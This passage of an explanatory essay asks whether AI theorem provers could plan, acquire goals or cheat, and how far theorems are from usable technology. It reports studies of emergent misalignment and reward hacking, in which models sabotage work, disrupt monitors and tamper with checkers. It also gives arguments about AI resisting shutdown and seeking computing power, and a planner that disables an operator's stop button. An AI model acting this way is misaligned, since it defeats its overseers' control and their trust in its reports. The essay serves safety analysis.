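For a developer who uses a general-purpose model to do mathematics, it makes little practical difference whether the training creates planning ability or brings it out, because the model can plan either way. It matters a great deal for the proof-only system, which has never read a recipe or a repair manual and so has no knowledge of that kind to bring out. The experiments don't show whether that system would learn to plan from proofs alone.

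### The missing experiment

To find out, researchers would need to train a capable model from scratch on formal mathematics alone, then see whether it could plan in an unfamiliar environment. None of the experiments above did this. Testing such a model would be awkward, because it couldn't read a question in English. But the researchers could express the test in symbols, as Kokel and colleagues did when they generated their questions. In the planning language they used, a state s is a set of facts. Each action a has a set of facts that must be true beforehand, a set that it adds and a set that it deletes. Taking the action produces the new state

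(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which means the old facts without the deleted ones, plus the added ones.

A world described this completely is already a mathematical object. A user could define its rules in Lean and ask the proof-only system to prove that some sequence of actions reaches the goal. A constructive proof would contain the sequence. If the system were good enough at proving theorems, it would therefore need no transfer to produce plans for any world that people could formalise, so restricting its training to mathematics wouldn't prevent this kind of planning.

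Acting in an environment requires more, because the agent usually doesn't know all the facts. In the household simulation, it has to look for the potato, notice that a cupboard is empty and change its plan. The experiment should therefore use worlds that the model can learn about only by acting. No model would do well at first, so the experiment should measure how much each one improves with the same amount of practice.

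The two provers proposed earlier for a fair test of mathematical skill, one of which has also read general text, could take this test too. A clear answer would require at least two more models of the same size:

- a model trained on formal symbols that require no search for a proof, such as lists of true statements
- a network with no previous training

If the mathematics-only prover learned much faster than the untrained network and the model trained on symbols, it must have learned something useful for acting from proving theorems. Its advantage should be largest in tasks that require looking several steps ahead. If it learned no faster, narrow training data would offer some protection, at least at the level of ability the researchers tested. Comparing it with the prover also trained on human text would show how much that text contributes. None of these results would show whether a model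 that plans well also has goals of its own.

Neither AlphaGeometry nor AlphaProof could stand in for the mathematics-only prover. AlphaGeometry's formal language can't describe a cupboard or a potato. Lean, the language AlphaProof uses, could describe both, but AlphaProof's pretraining would still make it unclear where any planning ability came from.

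## Does solving hard problems require a system that pursues goals?

A prover has to pursue a goal of some kind. It chooses intermediate results to prove, decides how long to work on each, and tries something else when one fails. Researchers disagree about whether a system that becomes very good at proving theorems will also have goals outside the proof, such as staying switched on or getting more computing power. Nobody has tested this on a capable system trained only on mathematics, so the evidence consists of arguments about what training produces and experiments on general language models.

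### Does mathematical skill bring other skills with it?

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether solving hard problems requires a system that pursues goals, on a chat server that MIRI had set up. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suspected that an AI trained to prove theorems could far surpass humans without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was underestimating how much proving theorems has in common with reasoning about the real world. Humans prove theorems with reasoning that their ancestors used to make stone tools and deal with each other. If a machine acquired equally general reasoning from mathematics, it might be able to apply it to tools and people. Yudkowsky compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars and needs very little change to drive blue ones, even if it never saw one in training.

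This comparison assumes that training finds general reasoning, not a large collection of mathematical tricks. Yudkowsky expected this because hard problems contain many smaller problems. A training process could find a separate method for each, but it will probably first come across a few methods that work on all of them. Knowing when to give up on an approach, for example, is useful in every branch of mathematics and in most other activities.

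Yudkowsky, however, made a partial exception for theorem proving. He thought a network that had memorised many fairly shallow patterns, combined with a search program like AlphaZero's, might prove theorems at a superhuman level without being an agent in the dangerous sense. He still expected such systems to become dangerous eventually, but at a higher level of ability than systems trained for most other tasks. His main complaint was that he knew of no theorem whose proof would prevent a catastrophe. Bob makes the same complaint about the provability oracle.

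He was more worried about science, for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means planning for physical effects. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider would fall somewhere between a prover and an active scientist.

Ngo accepted that very capable systems might need the general reasoning Yudkowsky described, but thought AI could do a lot of useful work before reaching that point. Humans evolved by surviving and competing with each other, so it isn't surprising that many of them seek power. Training on mathematics doesn't directly reward seeking power, and it may not reward long-term memory either. Without that memory, a system could reason well for a few hours but lose track of a plan that takes a month. Ngo added in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*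 that AI had solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with much less general ability than people had expected.

General-purpose models produced most of the famous mathematical results of 2026, so mathematics has turned out to be less like chess than Ngo's argument implies. But this doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's view, because those models didn't get their general abilities from mathematics.

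### Do agents think better than tools?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that we should expect agents to replace tools, partly for the economic reason that people are slow. If a human check takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast, so a check that takes half the time limits the gain to a doubling. This creates little incentive to turn a theorem prover into an agent, because a program already does the checking. The incentive to remove the human is stronger when someone has to decide what to do with the theorem.

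Branwen's other reason is that agency improves thinking. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, and reasons better if it can choose which parts of a problem get more computation. Branwen also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can decline to act when acting doesn't help. This assumes the agent has enough experience to recognise those occasions.

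AlphaProof supports part of this argument. It chooses which branches of a proof to explore, and it trains on variants of the hardest problems before trying the originals. But these choices affect only its own computation. A prover that spends another hour on a lemma is more of an agent by Branwen's standard, even though it has done nothing in the outside world. Acting on the outside world improves a system's thinking mainly when the problem requires information from it. A chemistry problem may require an experiment for this reason, but what follows from a set of axioms doesn't depend on experimental results.

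The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes another way for a tool to turn into an agent. A user might ask the tool for the best plan that uses only resources the user controls. The tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. This can happen only if the question is about the user's resources, and most theorems have nothing to do with them.

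The outside world does have one thing that would help with almost any theorem, which is more computing power.

### Drives that serve almost any goal

Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk that sufficiently powerful AI systems would share certain "drives", because the same few things help with almost any goal. He explicitly included theorem provers among these systems. His main example, developed further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. It would resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to get money and computing power, improve its own software, and stop anyone from changing its goal.

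Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will unplug it before it plays any of them. Its expected number of wins is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. If it gave up five games to prevent the unplugging, it would expect 995. The robot only needs to count future wins, know about the plug, and have some way to protect it; it doesn't need to fear death or dislike its owner.

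Omohundro later wrote each drive as a single conditional sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). For example, if the goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, the system should try to get more resources. These sentences are hard to dispute for a system that chooses its actions by their effects on the future of the world. Ordinary chess programs instead choose moves by comparing positions on the board, which contain no information about whether the computer might be unplugged.

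### What a proof reward selects for

AlphaProof's task is like chess in this respect. The system works entirely inside Lean, and nothing that happens elsewhere changes the proof or the score.

The proof-only system's reward is just as isolated. Suppose two versions of its network write exactly the same proofs during training, but one does so as part of a plan to gain influence. Both get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one with the plan. If the planning uses up some of the network's limited capacity, that version will prove slightly fewer theorems, and training will select against it. This isolation is close to the consequence invariance that LawZero requires of its predictor.

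That is a good reason not to expect outside goals, but it doesn't rule them out. Training tests a network in only some situations, so the network may learn a goal that matches the intended one in those situations but differs in others. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making this what they consciously want. A prover could similarly learn to aim for "whatever makes the checker accept" instead of "a valid proof", and the difference wouldn't show until there was a way to get an invalid proof accepted.

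Developers could also connect the reward to the world without meaning to. If they score a proof by how many seconds it takes, anything that slows the computer down will affect the score. If they ask mathematicians to rate theorems for interest, the score will depend on what people find impressive.

### When would more computing power help?

More computing power would often help the proof-only system. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

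1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99% for 5,000. Omohundro's conditional sentence about resources is therefore true of this system.

To seek more computing power, the system would have to know that it runs on a computer, that other computers exist, and that some action would let it use them. Its mathematics might include the theory of computation, which describes what a machine can do in a given number of steps. But it could not learn from a theorem that it is such a machine, or that people own others. It might learn from experience that the checker rejects proofs above a certain length, which is a fact about its own situation. It could respond by writing shorter proofs, but none of its available actions would raise the limit.

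A general-purpose model used for mathematics already has most of this knowledge, and if it can run code on a network, it may also have the means. For that model, the main protection has to come from its goals or from outside controls.

### When would a faulty checker help?

A faulty checker would help the system even more than extra computing power, because the system could then earn a reward for every statement, including false ones. But the proof-only system could not change the checker's program, because it has no knowledge of files and operating systems and no access to them.

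Exploiting a bug that already exists requires much less. The system submits many proofs, and one of them might trigger a bug by accident. The checker would accept that proof, and training would reward it and make similar proofs more likely. The system wouldn't need to know what a bug was, or that anybody would object. The Lean bug that Ramana Kumar used in July 2026 could have earned such a system reward for any statement, because it made every statement provable.

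Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, describes the same problem in a chess robot with an internal counter that records its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can increase the counter without playing. Doing so would achieve nothing if its goal is to win actual games. The proof-only system's reward comes from the checker's verdict, so it resembles the robot whose goal is a high counter.

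This makes cheating the most plausible kind of unwanted goal for the proof-only system. Cheating is fairly easy to detect, because developers can run a second checker or include statements they know to be false and see whether the system "proves" any. Undetected cheating would produce false theorems, which could do serious damage if engineers relied on them, but it wouldn't give the system any influence over its operators.

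### Dangerous plans from a system without goals

In their debate, Ngo suggested a planner that only considers hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer than a system pursuing goals in its actual situation, but he thought much of the danger lay in the plan, whatever produced it. He pointed out that somebody could describe the real world to the planner as if it were hypothetical, and the resulting plan could be just as dangerous.

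The proof-only system could be used in this way, because it can find plans for any world that a user describes formally. Suppose a user describes a factory robot that must deliver a part within 20 steps, and an operator who can stop the robot at any time by pressing a button. The user asks for a plan and a proof that it always succeeds. While the button works, no plan can guarantee success, because the operator might press it. If the robot can disable the button before the operator can press it, a valid plan may begin with that step.

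Disabling the button follows from the user's request for a guarantee, just as protecting the plug follows from the chess robot's goal, even though the prover has no goal of keeping the robot running. The user could prevent this by requiring the button to keep working, and the system would then prove that no guaranteed plan exists. But the user has to think of that requirement, and a detailed description of the real world would need a great many like it.

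### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments have shown that narrow training can change a language model's behaviour much more broadly. This complicates the reasoning so far, which suggests that a narrow reward produces narrow goals, apart from possible cheating.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A copy trained on secure code didn't behave this way. The headline rate of misaligned answers was 20%, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after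 seeing the results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Training on wrong mathematics can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including mathematics, science and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). All became broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. When a user asked the car-maintenance model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, although the team tried this only with code and with health, legal and car advice.

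To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components called features. One feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Their explanation is that the model had learned from human text how malicious characters talk, and training on wrong answers made it more likely to talk like one.

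In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Training a model on those documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but training it on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The persona may come from the stories, but something about the form of the training data seems to affect whether the model adopts it.

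In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. Before harmful training, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the training data. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Models simply instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

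These findings may be compatible, since distance could predict where the misaligned behaviour appears and persona features could describe what it looks like. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, still treats the cause as an open question.

The effect is also less consistent than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Other data can have a stronger effect on smaller models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised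 its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

### When models learn to cheat

Developers of a theorem prover wouldn't deliberately train it on wrong answers, but they might accidentally reward cheating. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through instructions or invented documents. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Preventing the cheating stopped this, as did varied safety training and instructions during training that presented cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

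Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). They found that most of the models learned to cheat, but that misalignment varied widely. The table shows some of their most misaligned runs. The average covers six tests, two of which are also listed separately in the table.

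| Model | How it learned about the cheats | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

A single test, about framing a colleague, accounts for most of the highest average. Without it, the first Olmo 7B run would average only about 2.4%. A comparison model that could not cheat also became slightly more misaligned during training, so cheating may not explain all of the increase.

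In another 2026 experiment, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable scoring and let the models discover the cheats themselves. Both learned to cheat and often did so on new tasks, but they showed almost no new misalignment on Anthropic's six tests. Training on bad examples did make both models misaligned, so they weren't immune. The researchers suspect the models learned a collection of cheating strategies rather than a new character.

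In one new test, a model could take more processors than it was allowed, the kind of behaviour Omohundro predicted. The model cheated more as training went on, but it also found an unexpected method, doing long calculations in advance. It seems to have learned to raise its score by any means it noticed, of which taking more computing power was only one.

Models also learn to tamper with the software that checks their answers on mathematical tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models a mathematics task that they could pass either by solving it or by altering the checker. The models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the worked examples they were trained on contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

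Changing what a model believes about cheating may not be enough to prevent the wider effects. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model still became misaligned when it later learned to cheat on coding problems.

Agents can also focus on their score instead of their task outside experiments designed to encourage cheating. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in a July security evaluation had left their assigned task, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

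### What applies to a system without human text?

The persona explanation gives little reason to worry about the proof-only system, because the system's training data contains no text about villains. The distance explanation gives little reason either, because it predicts that bad behaviour spreads to similar inputs, and all of this system's inputs are formal mathematics. Neither explanation has been tested on a model trained without human text, but under both, wrong proofs would be unlikely to teach such a system to threaten people.

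The evidence about cheating applies better to the proof-only system, because cheating doesn't depend on language. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game from its score. It drove in circles to collect bonus points and never finished the race. A prover could similarly exploit its checker. *Countdown-Code* suggests another risk. The proof-only system learns partly from mathematics it produced earlier, so if a few false proofs got into that material, later training might make cheating more common. Rechecking old proofs after every bug fix to the checker would reduce this risk.

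All of this evidence is directly relevant to general-purpose models that do mathematics. They were trained on text about villains, computers and tests, and developers increasingly give them tools to act on that information.

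## How far is a theorem from a usable technology?

The factoring program in the earlier example would be dangerous as soon as the prover returned it, because attackers could run it against keys already in use. A computer has also checked the Navier–Stokes proof, but nobody could do anything comparable with it. How much a result matters in practice depends on what still has to happen before it has an effect.

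### What gives a result practical force

A result can show that something exists without giving any way to find it. Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640 that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then dividing a^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2³² by 33 leaves 4, so 33 isn't prime and must have smaller factors. But the calculation doesn't produce those factors, which somebody trying to break an RSA key would need. A constructive proof is more useful because it contains a method. An existence result can still help, because it shows people which efforts can succeed. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, which the physicists who built it had not known when they started.

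A method also has to be fast at the sizes people use. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies, now called the fast Fourier transform. For a million measurements, the direct method takes about a trillion steps, while theirs takes about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. Engineers adopted it within a few years. The physicist Richard Garwin had pushed for the computer program because he wanted to use it to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

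Some results matter because people have built systems that rely on the opposite being true. RSA's users rely on factoring being hard, for example, whereas a bridge doesn't rely on any open conjecture. A result that breaks such a system can take effect much more suddenly than a helpful theorem, which spreads only as fast as people adopt it, because a single attacker is enough to cause harm.

Finally, using a result may take materials, equipment or hands-on skill. In 1994 Peter Shor published a fast factoring method for quantum computers, machines that calculate with quantum states. The method is explicit and would break RSA encryption even with full-sized keys. As the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) points out in *Cryptopocalypse*, people still use RSA 32 years later because nobody has built a quantum computer that could run the attack. Recht is a sceptic who isn't frightened by the prospect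 of such a machine. But the missing equipment protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once someone builds the machine.

### Hardy's two examples

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that "no one has yet discovered any warlike purpose" for number theory or relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years.

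Relativity had a military use within five years, at least in the sense that physicists used Einstein's equation E = mc² to calculate how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Number theory took until the 1970s, when it became the basis of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Armies and intelligence agencies need this as much as banks do. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found a version of RSA in 1973, which the agency kept secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently in 1977.

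A toy key shows how directly RSA uses number theory. Its owner picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets back 4 as the remainder. The secret exponent 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, and 20 = (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Leonhard Euler's theorem, published in 1763, guarantees that raising any number that shares no factor with 33 to the 20th power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 1. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the 7, but in a 2,048-bit key the public number has 617 digits.

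Euler's theorem waited more than two centuries to be used in public-key cryptography. The theorem already gave a method that needs no special materials, but this use also required computers and the idea that part of a key could be public. Both now exist, so the long delay is a poor guide to how soon the next useful result in number theory would be applied. Hardy's mistake was to judge the theorems without considering what people might later build around them.

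### From fission to the bomb

Nuclear fission shows how long even a short theory can take to become a technology. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that uranium nuclei had split, and calculated that each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few for a typical chemical reaction. By the spring of 1939 other physicists had shown that splitting also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of a rare form of uranium, not tonnes. Their figure was too low, but it helped persuade the British government that a bomb was feasible.

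So a small number of people with modest laboratories got from the discovery to a convincing case for a weapon in about 15 months. The first test came more than five years later, in July 1945. By then the United States had spent roughly $2 billion on the bomb and was employing more than 100,000 people to build it. More than four-fifths of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the nuclear material. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%.

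Some of the theory has since become ordinary teaching material. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo (2026) recalls calculating the minimum radius of a bomb as an undergraduate and finding it strange that nobody discussed the consequences. Many thousands of students must have done similar exercises, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Fissile material is still very hard to produce, and governments watch closely for anyone who tries.

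A theoretical research AI that improved the design of a bomb would help with the 4%. The history is less reassuring about a result that eased the bottleneck, such as a much cheaper way to produce the material. People would still have to build the plant, but they might no longer need the resources of a state to do it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI settled a question about computation that looked, on its face, much closer to practice. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", as in

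(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D).

The obvious method tries every way of setting the variables to true or false, which takes about 2ⁿ steps for n variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that needs roughly φⁿ steps, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. This is still exponential, but for 100 variables it cuts the work from about 10³⁰ steps to about 10²¹.

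Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that exponential growth is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives OpenAI's bound. Apart from a much smaller factor, the number of steps is at most

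2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c somebody proposes, the exponent eventually falls below cn, so the hypothesis is false.

However, the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If C were 1, which is far too generous, and logarithms were taken to base 2, the fraction for a million variables would be 0.97, so the bound would hardly improve on trying every possibility. The fraction for the 1985 algorithm is 0.69 at every size, and the new bound would not beat that until the formula had about 2⁸⁶ variables, or nearly 10²⁶.

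The actual algorithms are much further from use. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider published *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note that uses OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithms stop trying every possibility. For the main algorithm, the formula must have at least 2^(10^10) variables. A better one, in an appendix, still tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On any formula that a computer could store, OpenAI's method is therefore an exhaustive search, which people could already do.

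Computer scientists call methods like this "galactic algorithms", and *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) applies the term to OpenAI's result. Recht gives an even larger threshold than Szeider does, but he got it from ChatGPT, whereas Szeider published a script that reproduces his own. Checking a proof also reveals little about whether the result is useful. Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound, but the result of the Lean check would be the same whether the algorithm became useful at 50 variables or at 2^131071.

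### Could better versions become practical?

An impractical first version can lead to a practical one. Linear programming is a standard way to plan production and transport. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first method for it with a running time guaranteed not to grow exponentially, but the method was too slow to compete with older ones. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar published a method that had the same kind of guarantee and was also fast in practice. Industry now widely uses methods derived from it.

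AI could shorten that wait, because it can help improve a result as well as find it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens, compared with 130 billion for the Navier–Stokes proof. By October 30, in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) had used Claude models to work out the formula size at which this algorithm would overtake the best existing ones, and to reduce that size. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover fell from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. For general formulas, he still estimates a crossover at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

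Majdoddin also explains why such improvements don't make the algorithm practical. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K linked tables and merges them in levels. Each extra level squares K, doubling its number of digits, but reduces the exponent only by a factor of about √2. Making the exponent 32 times smaller takes ten levels and about 1,000 times as many digits. Using a simplified model of the running time, Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can beat the best existing methods on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside that class, but he estimates that even with plausible improvements, it would start to beat existing methods only near 2^370,000 variables.

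Other researchers have made the proof easier to follow. According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page version, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, in November, with extensive help from ChatGPT. A shorter proof may help somebody find a different kind of algorithm, but it doesn't make this kind faster. On present evidence, a usable method would need a new idea.

A related result from the same month shows that an algorithm's speedup can also be too small to matter. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had conjectured that this takes about n² steps. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found a method that takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the steps, even if each step took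 no longer than before. Other researchers soon found faster versions, so this gap between theorem and usable technology may be easier to close.

### What depended on the hypothesis

The refutation had its main effect inside theoretical computer science. Researchers had used ETH to argue that the known algorithms for many other problems were close to the best possible. Those arguments no longer work, but Computational Complexity notes that their conclusions may still be true.

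A faster 3-SAT algorithm would not necessarily speed up the thousands of other problems that people can rewrite as 3-SAT, because the rewriting often adds a great many variables. For example, Subset Sum is the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The best known method takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^50 for a list of 100 numbers. If the 3-SAT version of that list had 10,000 variables, an algorithm that cut the exponent by nine-tenths would still take 2^1000 steps, far more than the direct method.

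Modern encryption doesn't depend on ETH either. Trying every possible factor of a 2,048-bit RSA number would take up to about 2^1024 steps, but the best public methods for ordinary computers need only around 2^112. These methods already run in subexponential time, which grows more slowly than any exponential, and key sizes allow for that. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes the general point that weakening an assumption about hardness needn't break a system in use. A proof that P = NP would give a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, but even that would threaten encryption only if the method were fast enough to run.

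The effect on quantum computing seems to be small too. Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one can be rewritten as a counting version of 3-SAT, so the refutation might have reduced the advantage of quantum computers. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the refutation probably hasn't changed much, partly because the new algorithms are unlikely to be practical.

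The refutation contains an explicit method and needs no laboratory, but the method doesn't work at any realistic size, and no deployed system relied on such a method not existing. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* modestly calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

### From a toxic candidate to a weapon

In chemistry, a computer can produce the theoretical part very quickly. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the search mentioned earlier, in which researchers set a drug-design model to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it. They ran it in preparation for a Swiss conference on how new technology could affect chemical and biological weapons. The model produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

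Each candidate is a structure with a predicted score, and the predictions may often be wrong. As an invented example, suppose one molecule in a thousand is as toxic as the search requires, and the predictor is right about 99% of the molecules that are toxic enough and 99% of those that aren't. Among a million molecules, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 9% of the flagged molecules would be toxic enough. The same problem affects any search for something rare.

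This is limited comfort, because 9% of 40,000 is still 3,600. A better reason to doubt that the list greatly increased the danger is that it included nerve agents chemists had known for decades. People who wanted to make a chemical weapon already had candidates, but they lacked controlled ingredients, equipment, and the ability to make and handle the substance without poisoning themselves or attracting the police.

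The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much those barriers matter, and that they can fail. German chemists had discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938, and Aum had a lot of money, trained chemists and its own production plant. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but it had planned to kill many more. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

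### Biological design tools

Biology has the same gap between a design and a working product, but AI is improving both the designs and the advice available to people in the laboratory. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues notes that AI-designed proteins often don't work, so researchers must make and test many to find a few that do. This can still be much faster than designing proteins by hand.

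In the most striking example that Bengio and colleagues review, researchers used a biological foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on biological data, to generate a substantially modified viral genome from scratch. It was the first whole genome designed by generative AI. The virus infects bacteria, not people, and trained scientists had to build it from the generated sequence. Bengio and colleagues also report that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than the natural versions. Legal limits on testing make it hard to know how many of these designs would work.

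Access to these tools is fairly open. One survey found that 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the leading tools was both risky and freely available. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

Computing costs are also falling. In an earlier protein-design project, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, which is more than most researchers can afford. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal general-purpose model then took just under four weeks to make more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times as fast on average. Anthropic published the improved code and announced a design competition in which a laboratory will test more than 5,000 entries. Once design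 is this cheap, laboratory testing limits how many candidates people can try.

### Can AI replace hands-on skill?

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find hard to write down, such as how to tell when a cell culture looks unhealthy. Ross King, who built some of the first robot scientists, still ranks humans above AI in this kind of understanding and in flexibility (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). He also observes that most scientific AI systems automate only one task.

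But part of this knowledge can be put into words. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, according to Bengio and colleagues, and some models can advise on a procedure as they watch it on video. With such help, a novice might recover from mistakes that would once have ended the attempt. It is less clear that the novice could carry out the advice, because repeating a failed experiment successfully takes steady technique, working equipment and the right materials as well as knowledge.

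Studies that measure this directly have given mixed results. They compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, usually on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Earlier studies found little or no benefit, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards substantially helped with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues caution that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and quickly became outdated as models improved. The newer result is probably a better guide to present systems, but larger studies need to confirm it.

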